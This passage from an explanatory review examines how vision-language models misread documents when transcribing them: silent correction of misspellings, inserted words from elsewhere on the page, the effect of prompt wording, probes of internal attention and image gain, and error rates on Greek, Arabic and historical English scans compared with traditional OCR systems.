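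The results for docTR also suggest a counting problem. Because docTR recognises each word from a separate image, a misspelled neighbour shouldn't affect it. Yet on look-alike pages it is counted as making about two extra errors per page on unaltered words, and less than one error in total on the altered ones. On scrambled pages, all 15 systems are reported to misread altered words only 1.1 to 1.5 times as often as unaltered ones, which is hard to believe of VLMs that have so much trouble with scrambled words in isolation.

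The count must be partly right, because nearly a third of the errors it assigns to Qwen3-VL's scrambled words are the original word. But if it assigns many of the other errors to the wrong words, FaithC4's misreading rates for altered words are too low, and so are any rewriting rates calculated from them. Qwen3-VL-4B restored the original for 4.9% of scrambled words in the single-word test, but for only about 1.2% on full pages. Lee and colleagues have released their code and data, so someone could settle the question by comparing the same unaltered words on the original and altered versions of each page.

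### Words from elsewhere on the page

Some of the wrong answers in the single-word test were prominent words from elsewhere on the page. On a page listing an audiobook about the keto diet, Qwen3-VL-4B gave "keto" when the highlighted word was an altered form of "health". It gave "robocalls" for "coverage" in a news article about robocalls, and "innovation" for "Leonardo" in an article about innovation. Lee and colleagues call this context leakage. They suggest that when an alteration makes a word unrecognisable, the model falls back on the most prominent word in the document.

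Another explanation fits the results better. Answers unrelated to the highlighted word made up about 4% of the total on altered pages and 2.8% on the original pages, which contained nothing unrecognisable. In the published examples, the model gave the same wrong word whether the letters were scrambled, replaced at random or replaced with look-alikes, so the letters seem to have had no influence. The model also gave no unrelated answers for scrambled words of ten or more letters, which scrambling changes the most.

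A model that failed to find the highlighted word would produce this pattern, since long words have larger highlights. If that is the cause, context leakage occurs when the model fills a gap with a word related to the page's subject, rather than when it overrides visible letters. Leakage could still matter when someone asks a VLM for a single field on a form, because the answer may be a real word from the wrong place. It is weaker evidence about full transcription, where the model doesn't have to search for a highlight.

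### A whole page or one line

Context can also reduce errors. In *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, Levchenko (2025) compared how well VLMs transcribed eighteenth-century Russian books when given a full page, a single line, or three lines of which they had to transcribe the middle one. The table gives the CER for five of the models.

| Model | Full page (%) | Single line (%) | Middle line of three (%) |
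|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9 | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.8 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.9 | 9.0 | 15.0 |

Seven of the 11 models in the full comparison had their lowest CER on full pages. The other four, including Claude 3.7, did best on single lines.

Most models did worse with three lines than with one, perhaps because some transcribed the neighbouring lines too. If extra context were the only difference, results for three lines should have fallen between those for one line and a full page. Cutting a page into lines can also clip letters, while a full page may leave fewer pixels per letter and gives the model more chances to skip or invent text. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably benefits from seeing the rest of the page, but the experiment can't separate that benefit from these other effects. Someone with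 a particular collection would have to try both line-by-line and full-page transcription.

### Telling a model not to correct

The simplest remedy for unwanted corrections is to forbid them. For two models, Lee and colleagues added to their standard prompt a warning that the page might contain typos, scrambled words or random strings, and an instruction to copy everything exactly without fixing any words. They then repeated the test with the models' reasoning setting switched on. These are the resulting word error rates on English pages:

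| Model | Prompt | Original (%) | Scrambled (%) | Look-alike (%) | Random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Standard | 0.29 | 2.33 | 2.34 | 1.98 |
| | No correction | 0.66 | 1.73 | 1.99 | 1.79 |
| | No correction, reasoning on | 0.29 | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Standard | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.88 | 0.99 |
| | No correction | 0.34 | 1.38 | 1.44 | 0.84 |
| | No correction, reasoning on | 0.44 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.85 |

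Lee and colleagues report that the instruction reduced the damage from altered words by roughly 30–50%. Part of that reduction came from a rise in the baseline, the WER on original pages. The total WER on altered pages fell by only 10–26%.

Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how many pages contain unusual text. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it raises the error rate by 0.37 points on ordinary pages and lowers it by 0.60 points on scrambled ones. It reduces total errors only if more than about 38% of the pages are as badly altered as FaithC4's scrambled pages. For Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold is about 20%. An editor may accept some extra errors to get fewer silent corrections, but Lee and colleagues report only error rates for this experiment, not how often the models restored the original word.

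The experiment shows little about the effect of reasoning because, even with the setting on, Qwen3-VL-4B produced no reasoning text and Qwen3.5-4B produced only empty blocks. Lee and colleagues take this as confirmation that the models treat transcription as direct perception. Yet the setting alone brought Qwen3-VL's WER on original pages back down from 0.66% to 0.29%, which suggests that small changes in the input can matter as much as the wording of the instruction. In the Uruguayan archive, switching on reasoning made Qwen 3.6 much worse at preserving names.

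Telling a model to be exact isn't enough to prevent errors on unfamiliar text. Karamolegkou and colleagues told the Qwen3-VL models to transcribe each page exactly as it appeared and keep all characters and accents, but the models still made many more errors on scrambled Greek.

Teachers need to see students' mistakes in homework, but *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) gives examples in which VLMs corrected them. The prompt in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), a benchmark of university students' handwritten solutions, includes a statement that the model is not a tutor and an instruction to preserve errors. It also includes the original problem to help with messy handwriting, which could undermine that instruction. If the problem specifies a 47-ohm resistor, this helps a model read a smudged 47, but it also makes the model more likely to output 47 when the student wrote 41 by mistake.

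### Stating the period, language or alphabet

Archivists usually know when and in what language a document was written, and can include this in the prompt. In an early test with Google's gemini-pro-vision, *Handwriting Recognition in Historical Documents with Multimodal LLM* (2024) compared three prompts: a plain request for an exact copy, one that also stated the century and language, and one that further asked the model to correct spelling and grammar. Their accuracies differed by only one or two percentage points. The model's CER was 34% on English, 56% on French and 74% on German, and in the worst cases it invented text unrelated to the page. It may have read too little of the handwriting for the additions to the prompt to help.

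Newer models respond more to prompt wording, though changing it sometimes makes them less accurate. Levchenko compared a short English prompt with longer ones in English and Russian that added details of the book and a list of expected characters. The longer Russian prompt reduced the CER of several models, including Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by up to 0.02, presumably meaning 2 percentage points. Results for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini changed little, and the longer English prompt sometimes increased errors. Because the longer prompts added the book details and the character list together, it is unclear which of them helped.

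A character list is useful when a model can see a character but outputs a more common one, as GPT-4.1 did with rare Chinese characters. *CHURRO* (2025), which presents a VLM for historical documents, added examples of historical characters to its prompt because most VLMs converted the text to modern English letters. One example was the long s, which looks like an f.

A list of expected words, such as the surnames in a parish, would be a stronger hint, but no published study seems to have tested one for transcription. It would probably help with blurred names and cause errors on names missing from the list. *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for this from a related task, finding Latin passages in books written mostly in other languages. When the prompt named categories that Qwen2.5-VL-32B tended to miss, the model found more of the Latin,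 but more of its answers were wrong.

A better prompt may greatly lower a VLM's error rate without improving its reading. *DISCO* (Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026) compared generic prompts with prompts written for each type of document. The tailored prompts lowered the VLMs' average CER from 204% to 51% on photographed signs and other multilingual scene text, and from 17.5% to 15.1% on handwriting, but did not lower it on medical prescriptions. A CER of 204% suggests a lot of extra text, and Benkirane and colleagues found that the VLMs were often too wordy. Much of the improvement on scene text therefore probably came from leaving out this extra text.

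The kind of document may matter more than the prompt. *Judge a Book by its Cover* (2025) reports more than three times the proportion of errors in handwritten legal documents as in meeting minutes. The legal documents use archaic language throughout, which would be harder for a model trained on modern text to predict. But they also differ from the minutes in other ways, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the language from that of the handwriting.

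VLMs can also introduce errors by misidentifying a text's period. When transcribing the Russian books, many inserted medieval letters that Peter the Great's reforms had already removed from this kind of type, although Levchenko had expected them to modernise the text. GPT-4o inserted such letters in 59% of the files. The insertions followed patterns. For example, the old letter omega appeared in prepositions and prefixes. Faded ink and worn type may explain some of the added accents, but not letters that appear in grammatically suitable places. The short prompt may have contributed, because it gave the correct century but also included an instruction to preserve the "Old Russian orthography", and "Old Russian" usually refers to the medieval language.

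## Measurements inside the models

When a VLM transcribes a printed "prbolem" as "problem", the output doesn't show what caused the error. The vision encoder may have produced nearly the same vision tokens for both spellings. If the tokens differed, the decoder may not have used the part that differed, or it may have had the information and still given the common word a higher probability. Only in this last case did the language prior override visual evidence. A sharper image might help with a weak encoder, but not with a decoder that gives too little weight to the visual information. Researchers have therefore started to measure what happens inside a model as it generates a word.

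### One highlighted word, layer by layer

The decoder of Qwen3-VL-4B has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. Each layer updates a vector for every position in the input. First, an attention step weights the other positions and brings in information from them. Then a feed-forward step transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

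Lee and colleagues recorded both steps during their single-word test, with its one highlighted word on each of 500 English pages. They compared each altered page with its original in two ways:

- Similarity is the cosine similarity between the two feed-forward outputs at the last input position. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
- The attention ratio is the attention weight on the highlighted word's image patches as the model chooses its first output token, divided by the same weight on the original page.

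| Layer | Similarity, scrambled | Similarity, look-alike | Similarity, random | Attention ratio, scrambled | Attention ratio, look-alike | Attention ratio, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9995 | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| 12 | 0.9998 | 0.9997 | 0.9994 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.978 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 28 | 0.942 | 0.922 | 0.898 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 1.02 |
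| 32 | 0.882 | 0.849 | 0.793 | 1.93 | 1.68 | 1.13 |
| 35 | 0.602 | 0.469 | 0.321 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.13 |

The similarity is measured at the end of the prompt, and information about the word has to get there from the image positions. That information seems to arrive from about layer 16 onwards, where the vectors begin to diverge, so the near-perfect similarity up to layer 12 doesn't mean that the alteration went undetected.

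Attention to the altered word rises in the early and late layers and mostly falls in the middle ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration and rewrites the word anyway. But the model restored the original for only 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of the look-alike words and none of the random strings. The averages in the table therefore come almost entirely from words the model did not rewrite, so they can't show how much attention the rewritten words received.

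### Twenty rewritten words

The 4.9% is only 20 words. The breakdown covers 409 of the 500 pages, presumably the ones where scrambling changed the highlighted word. That would explain why the average similarity at layer 35 is about 0.52 in the breakdown but 0.60 in the table above.

Lee and colleagues sorted the 409 words into quarters by their similarity at layer 35. Of the 20 rewritten words, 19 were in the quarter with the highest similarity, where about five would be expected by chance. The model rewrote about 19% of the words in that quarter. The paper gives the rate as 4.66%, but that is the 19 rewrites as a share of all the scrambled words.

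Lee and colleagues infer that the model rewrites an altered word when the alteration barely changes its internal representation, so the word is still recognisable enough for the language prior to restore. The association is strong, but "barely" is an overstatement. Even among the quarter of words with the highest similarity, the average is 0.73, far below the values in earlier layers, and the model left about four-fifths of those words unrestored.

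A simpler explanation is that the high similarity results from the word the model is about to output, rather than causing that output. At the last layer, the vector at the final position is used to predict the first output token. If the model is going to output "problem", this vector should resemble the one from the page that really says "problem", because both lead to the same token. Sorting the words by similarity at layer 20 or 24 would be a better test, since the output word may not be determined by then.

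Attention was slightly lower in the top quarter than in the bottom quarter (0.00009 against 0.00012). Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that attention doesn't determine rewriting. The difference could equally mean that the rewritten words received too little attention, or that they were short and covered fewer patches.

The rewritten words were indeed short:

| Letters | Scrambled words | Rewritten | Rewritten (%) | Average similarity at layer 35 |
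|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 5 | 7.6 | 0.607 |
| 5 | 72 | 6 | 8.3 | 0.584 |
| 6 | 70 | 7 | 10.0 | 0.578 |
| 7 | 63 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.475 |
| 8–9 | 86 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.458 |
| 10 or more | 52 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.391 |

The counts support a difference in rewrite rate between short and long words, but they don't establish the step function Lee and colleagues describe, with a clean cutoff between seven and eight letters. If the model rewrote 4.9% of words whatever their length, the chance of finding no rewrites among the 138 words of eight or more letters would be only about one in a thousand. But if the true rate for words of eight or nine letters were 3.2%, the same as for seven-letter words, the chance of finding none in a sample of 86 would still be about 6%.

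Word length may not be the cause, either, because scrambling damages long words more than short ones. On SceneFaith's signs, where the misspellings are smaller, VLMs restored long words more often than short ones.

### Measuring what the image adds

Karamolegkou and colleagues compared each token's probability with and without the image. In the notation used earlier, with v for the image, q for the prompt and y for the output tokens, the image gain of the token at position i is

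gain(yᵢ) = log P(yᵢ | v, q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log P(yᵢ | q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

To calculate a token's gain, the researchers fed a model's finished transcription back into the model one token at a time, once with the page image and once without, keeping the preceding text the same. A gain of 0 means the image did not change the token's probability. With natural logarithms, a gain of 3 means the image made the token about 20 times as probable.

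Suppose that each name in the blurred parish register is a single token. Without the image, the model gives "Smith" a probability of 87.5%, matching the seven Smiths for every Smyth. With the image, the probability falls to 70%, and the model outputs "Smith". The gain is

log(0.70 / 0.875) = −0.22

The image lowered the probability of the word that the model chose. If the model had instead misread "burned" in the earlier example as "buried", the image might have raised the probability of "buried" from 3% to 60%, a gain of 3.0. Both outputs are plausible wrong words, but only the first is due to the prior.

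The gain of the chosen word doesn't show how strongly the image favoured the right one. In the register example, the probability of "Smyth" rises from 12.5% to 30%, a gain of 0.88. This exceeds the chosen word's gain by 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, because the image favours "Smyth" by 3 to 1. Comparing the two gains would therefore show which word the image favoured according to the model, and by how much. Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated the gain only for the tokens that the models output, so their results can't show whether a prior overrode clear visual evidence or decided between words that the image supported about equally.

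### Greek and Arabic results

The analysis covers three VLMs, because the other two in the study didn't allow a valid comparison with and without the image. Karamolegkou and colleagues sorted the errors into three groups. In the first, the letters are right but an accent or a variant form is wrong. In the second, a different word in the same script replaces the printed one. In the third, Latin letters replace Greek or Arabic ones. These are the median gains:

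| Language and model | Correct text | Accent or variant errors | Wrong words | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, olmOCR-2-7B | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.17 | 5.67 |
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.12 | 1.88 | 2.04 | 4.10 |
| Greek, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.45 | 1.30 | 1.97 | 5.14 |
| Arabic, olmOCR-2-7B | 4.43 | 4.44 | 3.53 | 0.16 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-2B | 3.88 | 2.31 | 1.48 | 0.19 |
| Arabic, Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.12 | 3.46 | 2.50 | 1.41 |

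In Greek, the image made a typical wrong word from olmOCR-2 only about 1.2 times as probable as it was from the preceding text alone. For Qwen3-VL-8B the factor is about seven, which suggests that something on the page helped to trigger the wrong word. This difference isn't visible in the transcriptions, where about 32% of each model's wrong words are real Greek words.

Pages differ in difficulty, so Karamolegkou and colleagues also compared wrong words with accent and variant errors on the same page. The gain of wrong words is lower by 0.31 in olmOCR-2 (p = 0.031) and higher by 0.68 in Qwen3-VL-8B (p < 0.001). The difference of 0.10 in Qwen3-VL-2B is not significant. The olmOCR-2 result is the weakest support for a general claim about priors. If its p-value is unadjusted, the Holm correction for multiple tests that the paper applies to its scrambling results would raise it to 0.062.

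The Arabic results don't show this split. Wrong words have a lower median gain than accent and variant errors in all three models. However, Karamolegkou and colleagues report no significance tests for Arabic and treat the low-gain pattern as a finding about Greek only. Even the lowest Arabic median for wrong words, 1.48, means the image made the word more than four times as probable.

The Latin letters are easier to explain. Many Greek letters look like Latin ones, and the image strongly raises the probability of the Latin letters that appear in the Greek transcriptions. Arabic letters look nothing like Latin ones, and the image does little to raise the probability of the Latin letters in the Arabic transcriptions, so those probably come from the decoder.

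Low gain is not a reliable sign of an error, because correct Greek text has a lower median gain than accent errors in every model. A token that already has a probability of 50% without the image can gain at most 0.69, however much the model relied on the image. The calculation without the image also includes the text transcribed so far, much of which came from the image. This may be one reason correct text has a much higher gain in Arabic than in Greek. The Arabic test images are single lines of about ten words, whereas the Greek ones are whole pages, which give the model far more preceding text to predict from.

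Removing the image also doesn't isolate the language prior perfectly. A request to transcribe a missing page is an unusual input, so the model's prior may differ from the one it has when a page is present.

### Attention to the right part of the page

A VLM can also give a wrong answer while attending to the right part of the image. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions about images in which human annotators had marked the region containing the answer. The models' deeper layers gave these regions more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly.

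Liu and colleagues then darkened the parts of each image that had received little attention and asked the models again, using four sets of questions about text in documents and photographs. Exact-match accuracy rose by 3.6 to 11.1 points across eight VLMs. Instructing the models to attend to the evidence changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction.

These gains are weaker evidence than they seem that the models had already found the answer. For four of the eight VLMs, including the one that improved most, the attention came from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, because of a technical problem. Darkening the rest of a page also removes competing text, which could help a model that hadn't found the right line. Even a model that has found the right line could misread it, because its decoder could direct all its attention to "prbolem" and still not receive the order of the letters.

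High attention doesn't prove that the information affects the output, either. Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested this in *Where Vision Becomes Text* by switching off attention heads in Qwen3-VL-4B, the model that Lee and colleagues probed. Each layer has several heads, which weight the positions independently. Switching off the 93 heads that most favoured text over background lowered accuracy on questions about text by 8.2 points, compared with an average of 2.1 points for 93 random heads.

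Steinberg and Gal painted out the text in photographs and measured how the model's internal vectors changed. They then removed the main directions of this change from the vectors while the model answered questions about the original images. Doing this at layer 18 lowered scores by up to 69.6 points, far more than the previous intervention did. The model was most sensitive at layers 16 to 20, about where the vectors began to diverge in Lee and colleagues' probe.

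The agreement suggests that information from printed words reaches the rest of the model's computation in these layers, but the location depends on the material. The largest loss came at layer 30 on a broader text-reading benchmark and at layer 4 on infographics. The experiment doesn't address rewriting, because removing the information about the text altogether can't show how the model weighs it against a prior.

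### Blue bananas and blue strawberries

The most direct tests of a conflict between image and expectation use colours instead of words. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten VLMs pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. A model's internal vectors generally distinguished the blue banana from a yellow one about as well when the model favoured "yellow" as when it favoured "blue". A simple classifier could identify the colour from vectors a tenth of the way through each model, with nearly the same confidence whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

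In these failures, the models evidently encoded the colour but didn't use it. Whether the same holds for misspelled words is uncertain, because a banana's colour fills many image patches, while a letter on a page may occupy only part of one. An encoder that reliably captures the colour could still lose the difference between "prb" and "pro".

To test what causes the model's answer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied internal vectors from a run with the yellow banana into a run with the blue one. Copying them at every position changed 60–84% of the answers from the printed colour to the expected one, whereas copying only the last position changed at most 1%. This shows that information spread across the image positions determines the answer. It doesn't show that a prior influenced the answer, because the copied vectors come from a picture of a yellow banana and so carry visual evidence for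 "yellow" too.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, avoided this problem by keeping the image the same and changing the question. They showed five VLMs a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it was or what colour strawberries usually are. Using only pictures where a model answered both questions correctly, they found that answers from prior knowledge depended on 2.5–4.8% of the attention heads, mostly in the second half of the model. Switching off these heads changed 68–96% of the "red" answers to "blue", but altered only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the colour shown.

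Here, copying vectors at the last position did change the answers. The two results probably don't conflict, because Lietzow and colleagues saw the main effect in later layers, after information from the image had reached that position.

If similar heads cause models to correct misspellings, switching them off should make the models transcribe "prbolem" as printed, without affecting correctly spelled words. But the heads that supply an expected colour may play no part in correcting a misspelled word, because the question about strawberries explicitly asks for prior knowledge and a request to transcribe doesn't. The models' errors in the strawberry experiment were also mostly the opposite of those in transcription. When asked for the usual colour, the models often gave the one in the picture, and accuracy fell to between 18% and 56%.

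None of these interventions used misspelled words. A direct test would take misspelled words that a VLM had corrected in its transcription and train a classifier to tell "prbolem" from "problem" using only the vision tokens. If the classifier failed, the encoder had probably lost the letter order. If it succeeded, researchers could switch off attention heads one group at a time and check whether the model then transcribed the words as printed.

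## Errors on real scans

Most of the experiments so far used pages that researchers had typeset or altered. Ordinary documents can have faded ink, footnotes and old typefaces, so the errors users see may be quite different. Counting errors on real scans shows how often each kind occurs, although it is harder to tell what caused a given error.

### Greek and Arabic books

Karamolegkou and colleagues also ran the five VLMs and two traditional recognisers from their scrambling experiment on unaltered scans. The Greek scans are 90 pages from 30 scholarly editions, printed between the sixteenth and twentieth centuries. The Arabic scans are about 3,200 single lines from 15 nineteenth- and twentieth-century books. The table gives median error rates and the share of lines without errors.

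| System | Greek CER (%) | Greek WER (%) | Greek lines exact (%) | Arabic CER (%) | Arabic WER (%) | Arabic lines exact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 4.1 | 11.7 | 53.4 | 3.1 | 18.2 | 22.2 |
| Tesseract | 7.5 | 23.7 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 77.8 | 3.2 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1 | 17.8 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 57.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1 | 22.3 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 44.4 | 6.9 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4 | 26.3 | 11.8 | 10.5 | 43.8 | 6.5 |
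| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7 | 26.2 | 14.5 | 20.8 | 66.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0 | 34.0 | 6.2 | 17.6 | 60.0 | 4.2 |

Character error rate (CER) doesn't separate the traditional recognisers from the VLMs. In Greek, Kraken ties with LightOnOCR at 4.1%, and Tesseract does worse than every VLM except Qwen3-VL-2B. In Arabic, one traditional recogniser has the lowest CER and the other has the highest.

Much of Kraken's lead comes from its training data. The Kraken models were trained on the same kind of books as the test material, while Tesseract's were trained mainly on synthetic or modern print. Both engines have the same general design, so their 21.5-point gap in Arabic suggests how much the training material matters. In Greek, Kraken also received the correct position of every line, whereas the VLMs had to find the lines themselves.

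The tie with LightOnOCR understates Kraken's accuracy. Nearly a third of Kraken's Greek errors are page numbers, headings and notes that appear on the page but not in the reference transcription. Without them, Kraken makes about 77 errors per 1,000 words and LightOnOCR about 128. Kraken's errors also fall on fewer lines, leaving more than half of its lines ready for an editor to use.

### Misreadings that are real words

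If language priors shape the errors, a VLM's misreadings should be real words more often than a traditional recogniser's. To test this, Karamolegkou and colleagues took the misreadings with wrong letters, ignoring accents, and looked up each output in a word list. The table gives the share that were real words. It also gives the number of such errors per 1,000 words of text, calculated from the published counts.

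| System | Greek, % of misreadings | Greek, per 1,000 words | Arabic, % of misreadings | Arabic, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 17.1 | 2 | 21.9 | 23 |
| Tesseract | 21.2 | 9 | 34.3 | 112 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 16.3 | 4 | 40.6 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 24.2 | 13 | 44.1 | 147 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 24.7 | 18 | 40.3 | 132 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 32.2 | 21 | 50.4 | 111 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.2 | 17 | 49.9 | 115 |
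| All five VLMs | 27.2 | 15 | 44.5 | 124 |

Taken together, the VLMs have a higher share of misreadings that are real words than either traditional recogniser in both Greek and Arabic, and the differences are statistically significant. Most VLM misreadings are still non-words in both languages, and only olmOCR-2 in Arabic has a real-word share above half, by a small margin. In Greek, LightOnOCR has a lower share than both traditional recognisers. In Arabic, Tesseract's share is closer to those of the VLMs than to Kraken's.

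The comparison may be flawed because an accurate system misreads only the hardest words, and those may be more or less likely than easier words to be misread as other words. Karamolegkou and colleagues therefore repeated the Arabic count on the 946 words that every system got wrong, and the order of the systems stayed the same. Only 13 Greek words met this condition, too few for a comparison.

For someone using the text, the number of real-word errors matters more than their share of all errors. Tesseract leaves about as many real-word errors per thousand words of Arabic as olmOCR-2 or Qwen3-VL-8B, because it makes many more errors overall. Kraken leaves about a fifth as many. Choosing a traditional recogniser therefore reduces real-word errors only if it suits the material.

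### Accents, vowel marks and dots

Mistakes in the small accents and breathings above Ancient Greek letters account for 37–57% of the VLMs' errors, compared with 16–17% for the traditional recognisers. The VLMs make 56 to 224 such errors per 1,000 words, compared with 18 for Kraken and 42 for Tesseract. Arabic shows a similar difference in the marks for short vowels, which printers often omit and VLMs sometimes add or drop. The VLMs make 51 to 103 of these errors per 1,000 words, compared with 18 or 19 for the traditional recognisers.

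Wrong accents are weak evidence of a strong language prior. A good prior for Ancient Greek should often supply the right accent, because the word largely determines it. The VLMs may have lacked visual detail, since the software shrank any page larger than about a million pixels. Shrinking can't explain the Arabic errors, because each image held only one line. Adding a vowel mark that the printer left out is closer to what a prior would produce.

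Arabic also uses dots to tell apart letters with the same basic shape. Kraken gets these dots wrong 23 times per 1,000 words, Tesseract 18 times and the VLMs 13 to 22 times. Dot errors make up 11.2% of Kraken's total but only 2–3% of each VLM's, mainly because Kraken makes few other errors. Karamolegkou and colleagues treat this difference in shares as a sign that the two families fail differently, but the rates don't support that reading.

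### Loops, markup and foreign script

A VLM sometimes outputs text that doesn't transcribe the scan. Karamolegkou and colleagues counted an output as a loop if it contained the same word at least five times in a row. olmOCR-2 looped on one of the 90 Greek pages, and each VLM looped on between 0.1% and 1.5% of the Arabic lines. LightOnOCR added markup, such as formula or table code, to 6.7% of the Greek pages and 2.5% of the Arabic lines, and DeepSeek-OCR did so on 0.9% of the Arabic lines. Each of the five VLMs wrote Latin letters in between 0.1% and 2.7% of the Arabic lines. Kraken and Tesseract produced no loops, added markup or Latin letters in Arabic lines.

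Other kinds of stray text are less specific to VLMs. On the Greek pages, Tesseract confused Greek letters with Latin look-alikes more often than four of the five VLMs did. It also produced about 41 extra words per 1,000, more than any VLM except olmOCR-2.

Loops are rare, but they greatly raise the average error rate. LightOnOCR looped on 49 Arabic lines with an average CER of 6,894%, which raised its mean CER over all lines from 234% to 335%. Its median CER was only 15.4%. The 234% mean without loops implies that the model also added a great deal of text to other lines.

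The Uruguayan archive has the same gap between median and mean error. *When Low CER is Not Enough* reports that Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode has a median CER of 1.7%, far better than docTR's 5.7%. But its mean is 11.2%, slightly worse than docTR's 10.2%, because it fails badly on a few pages. Loops in that archive often begin at a long row of dots. Forms and tables of contents often contain such rows, but a benchmark of typeset prose probably wouldn't.

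### English and other well-covered languages

Ancient Greek and historical Arabic are unusual material for a VLM, but overall accuracy is also mixed in more common languages such as English and German. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025) compared VLMs with models from Transkribus, a widely used platform for transcribing handwriting. The VLMs did better on modern handwriting, with a CER below 5%, but the two were about equal on historical English, and neither was consistently better in other languages.

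Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, measured the share of errors that formed real words for seven systems on 25 public datasets. They compared each share with what random letter errors of the same kind would produce. This baseline matters because changing one letter in "had" often gives another word, while changing one in "strategically" almost never does.

| Material | Systems | Real words, % of letter errors | Expected by chance (%) |
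|---|---|---|---|
| English print | VLMs | 14 | 5 |
| English print | Traditional | 18 | 22 |
| English handwriting | VLMs | 57 | 14 |
| German print | VLMs | 30 | 3 |
| German print | Traditional | 4 | 5 |

In English print, the traditional recognisers have a higher share of real-word errors than the VLMs. However, the VLMs' errors are real words almost three times as often as random errors would be, while the traditional recognisers' errors are real words slightly less often than chance, so the influence of a prior is visible only in the comparison with chance. In German, the VLMs have the higher share even without that comparison. Nguyen and Zang could count real words in ten languages, and general-purpose VLMs exceeded chance in all but one combination of language and document type. The traditional recognisers stayed within 10 points of chance.

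The English handwriting figure is the highest in the table, as Bayes's rule predicts for text that is hard to read. However, the table has no traditional figure for handwriting, and the handwritten texts also differ from the printed ones in content.

Nguyen and Zang also had a language model rate how hard each error would be for a reader to notice and repair. On lines where a general-purpose VLM and EasyOCR, a traditional recogniser, made the same number of errors, the VLM's errors were rated harder to notice and repair in Chinese and Vietnamese but easier in English, French and Spanish. Wrong accents and tone marks help to explain this difference, because they can change a word completely in Vietnamese but matter little in Spanish. So a VLM's errors aren't always more harmful than a traditional recogniser's, even when a larger share of them are real words.

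*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with TrOCR, Microsoft's line recogniser, on about 10,000 lines from English books of the eighteenth century onward. Both models generate text autoregressively, and both were fine-tuned on the same 195,000 lines of similar print. Qwen's character error rate was 0.60% and TrOCR's was 1.05%. Qwen also lost less accuracy on black-and-white scans, which are lower in quality than the colour ones.

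The share of real-word errors did not clearly differ between the two models, but the examples differ in kind. Qwen turned "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced" and "Groans of the Britains" into "Gentleman of the Britains", and it modernised "Antient" to "Ancient". TrOCR more often stayed close to the letter shapes, though it also produced real but wrong words, such as "incapable" for "inequality".

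Some of Qwen's errors may come from the test itself. Vesalainen and colleagues gave the models one line at a time, and Qwen read "tarded not the execution" as "seemed not the execution". "Tarded" looks like the second half of "retarded", split across two lines, and a model given the whole page would also have seen the first half. Most of Qwen's errors are smaller than this one, with 82% involving only one or two characters.

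### Invented text and missing text

A traditional recogniser often outputs nothing when it can't read something. On a collection of handwritten Arabic documents, *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026) attributes 47.7% of Tesseract's errors to missing text, compared with 11.9% for VLMs. Invented text accounts for about 16% of errors for two general VLMs and 62.4% for QARI-OCR, a model specially trained to transcribe Arabic. The categories are rough, and these figures are again shares of each system's errors rather than error rates, but they suggest that training a VLM for a script doesn't prevent it from inventing text in that script.

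The Uruguayan researchers prompted their models to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. In their example, most of the VLMs still wrote plausible words for a patch of the page with no recoverable text. Each model wrote different words, which is good evidence that the words came from the models and not from the page.

Telling a model to guess can also make this worse. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe asking Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 to transcribe 20 cases from handwritten court rolls in abbreviated Latin. The prompt told the model to take its best guess instead of marking doubtful words. Gemini transcribed three cases acceptably, returned nothing for two, and invented lines in nine. A recogniser that the researchers had trained on about 3,600 lines from such rolls produced usable text for all 20.

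### Cases from archives and papers

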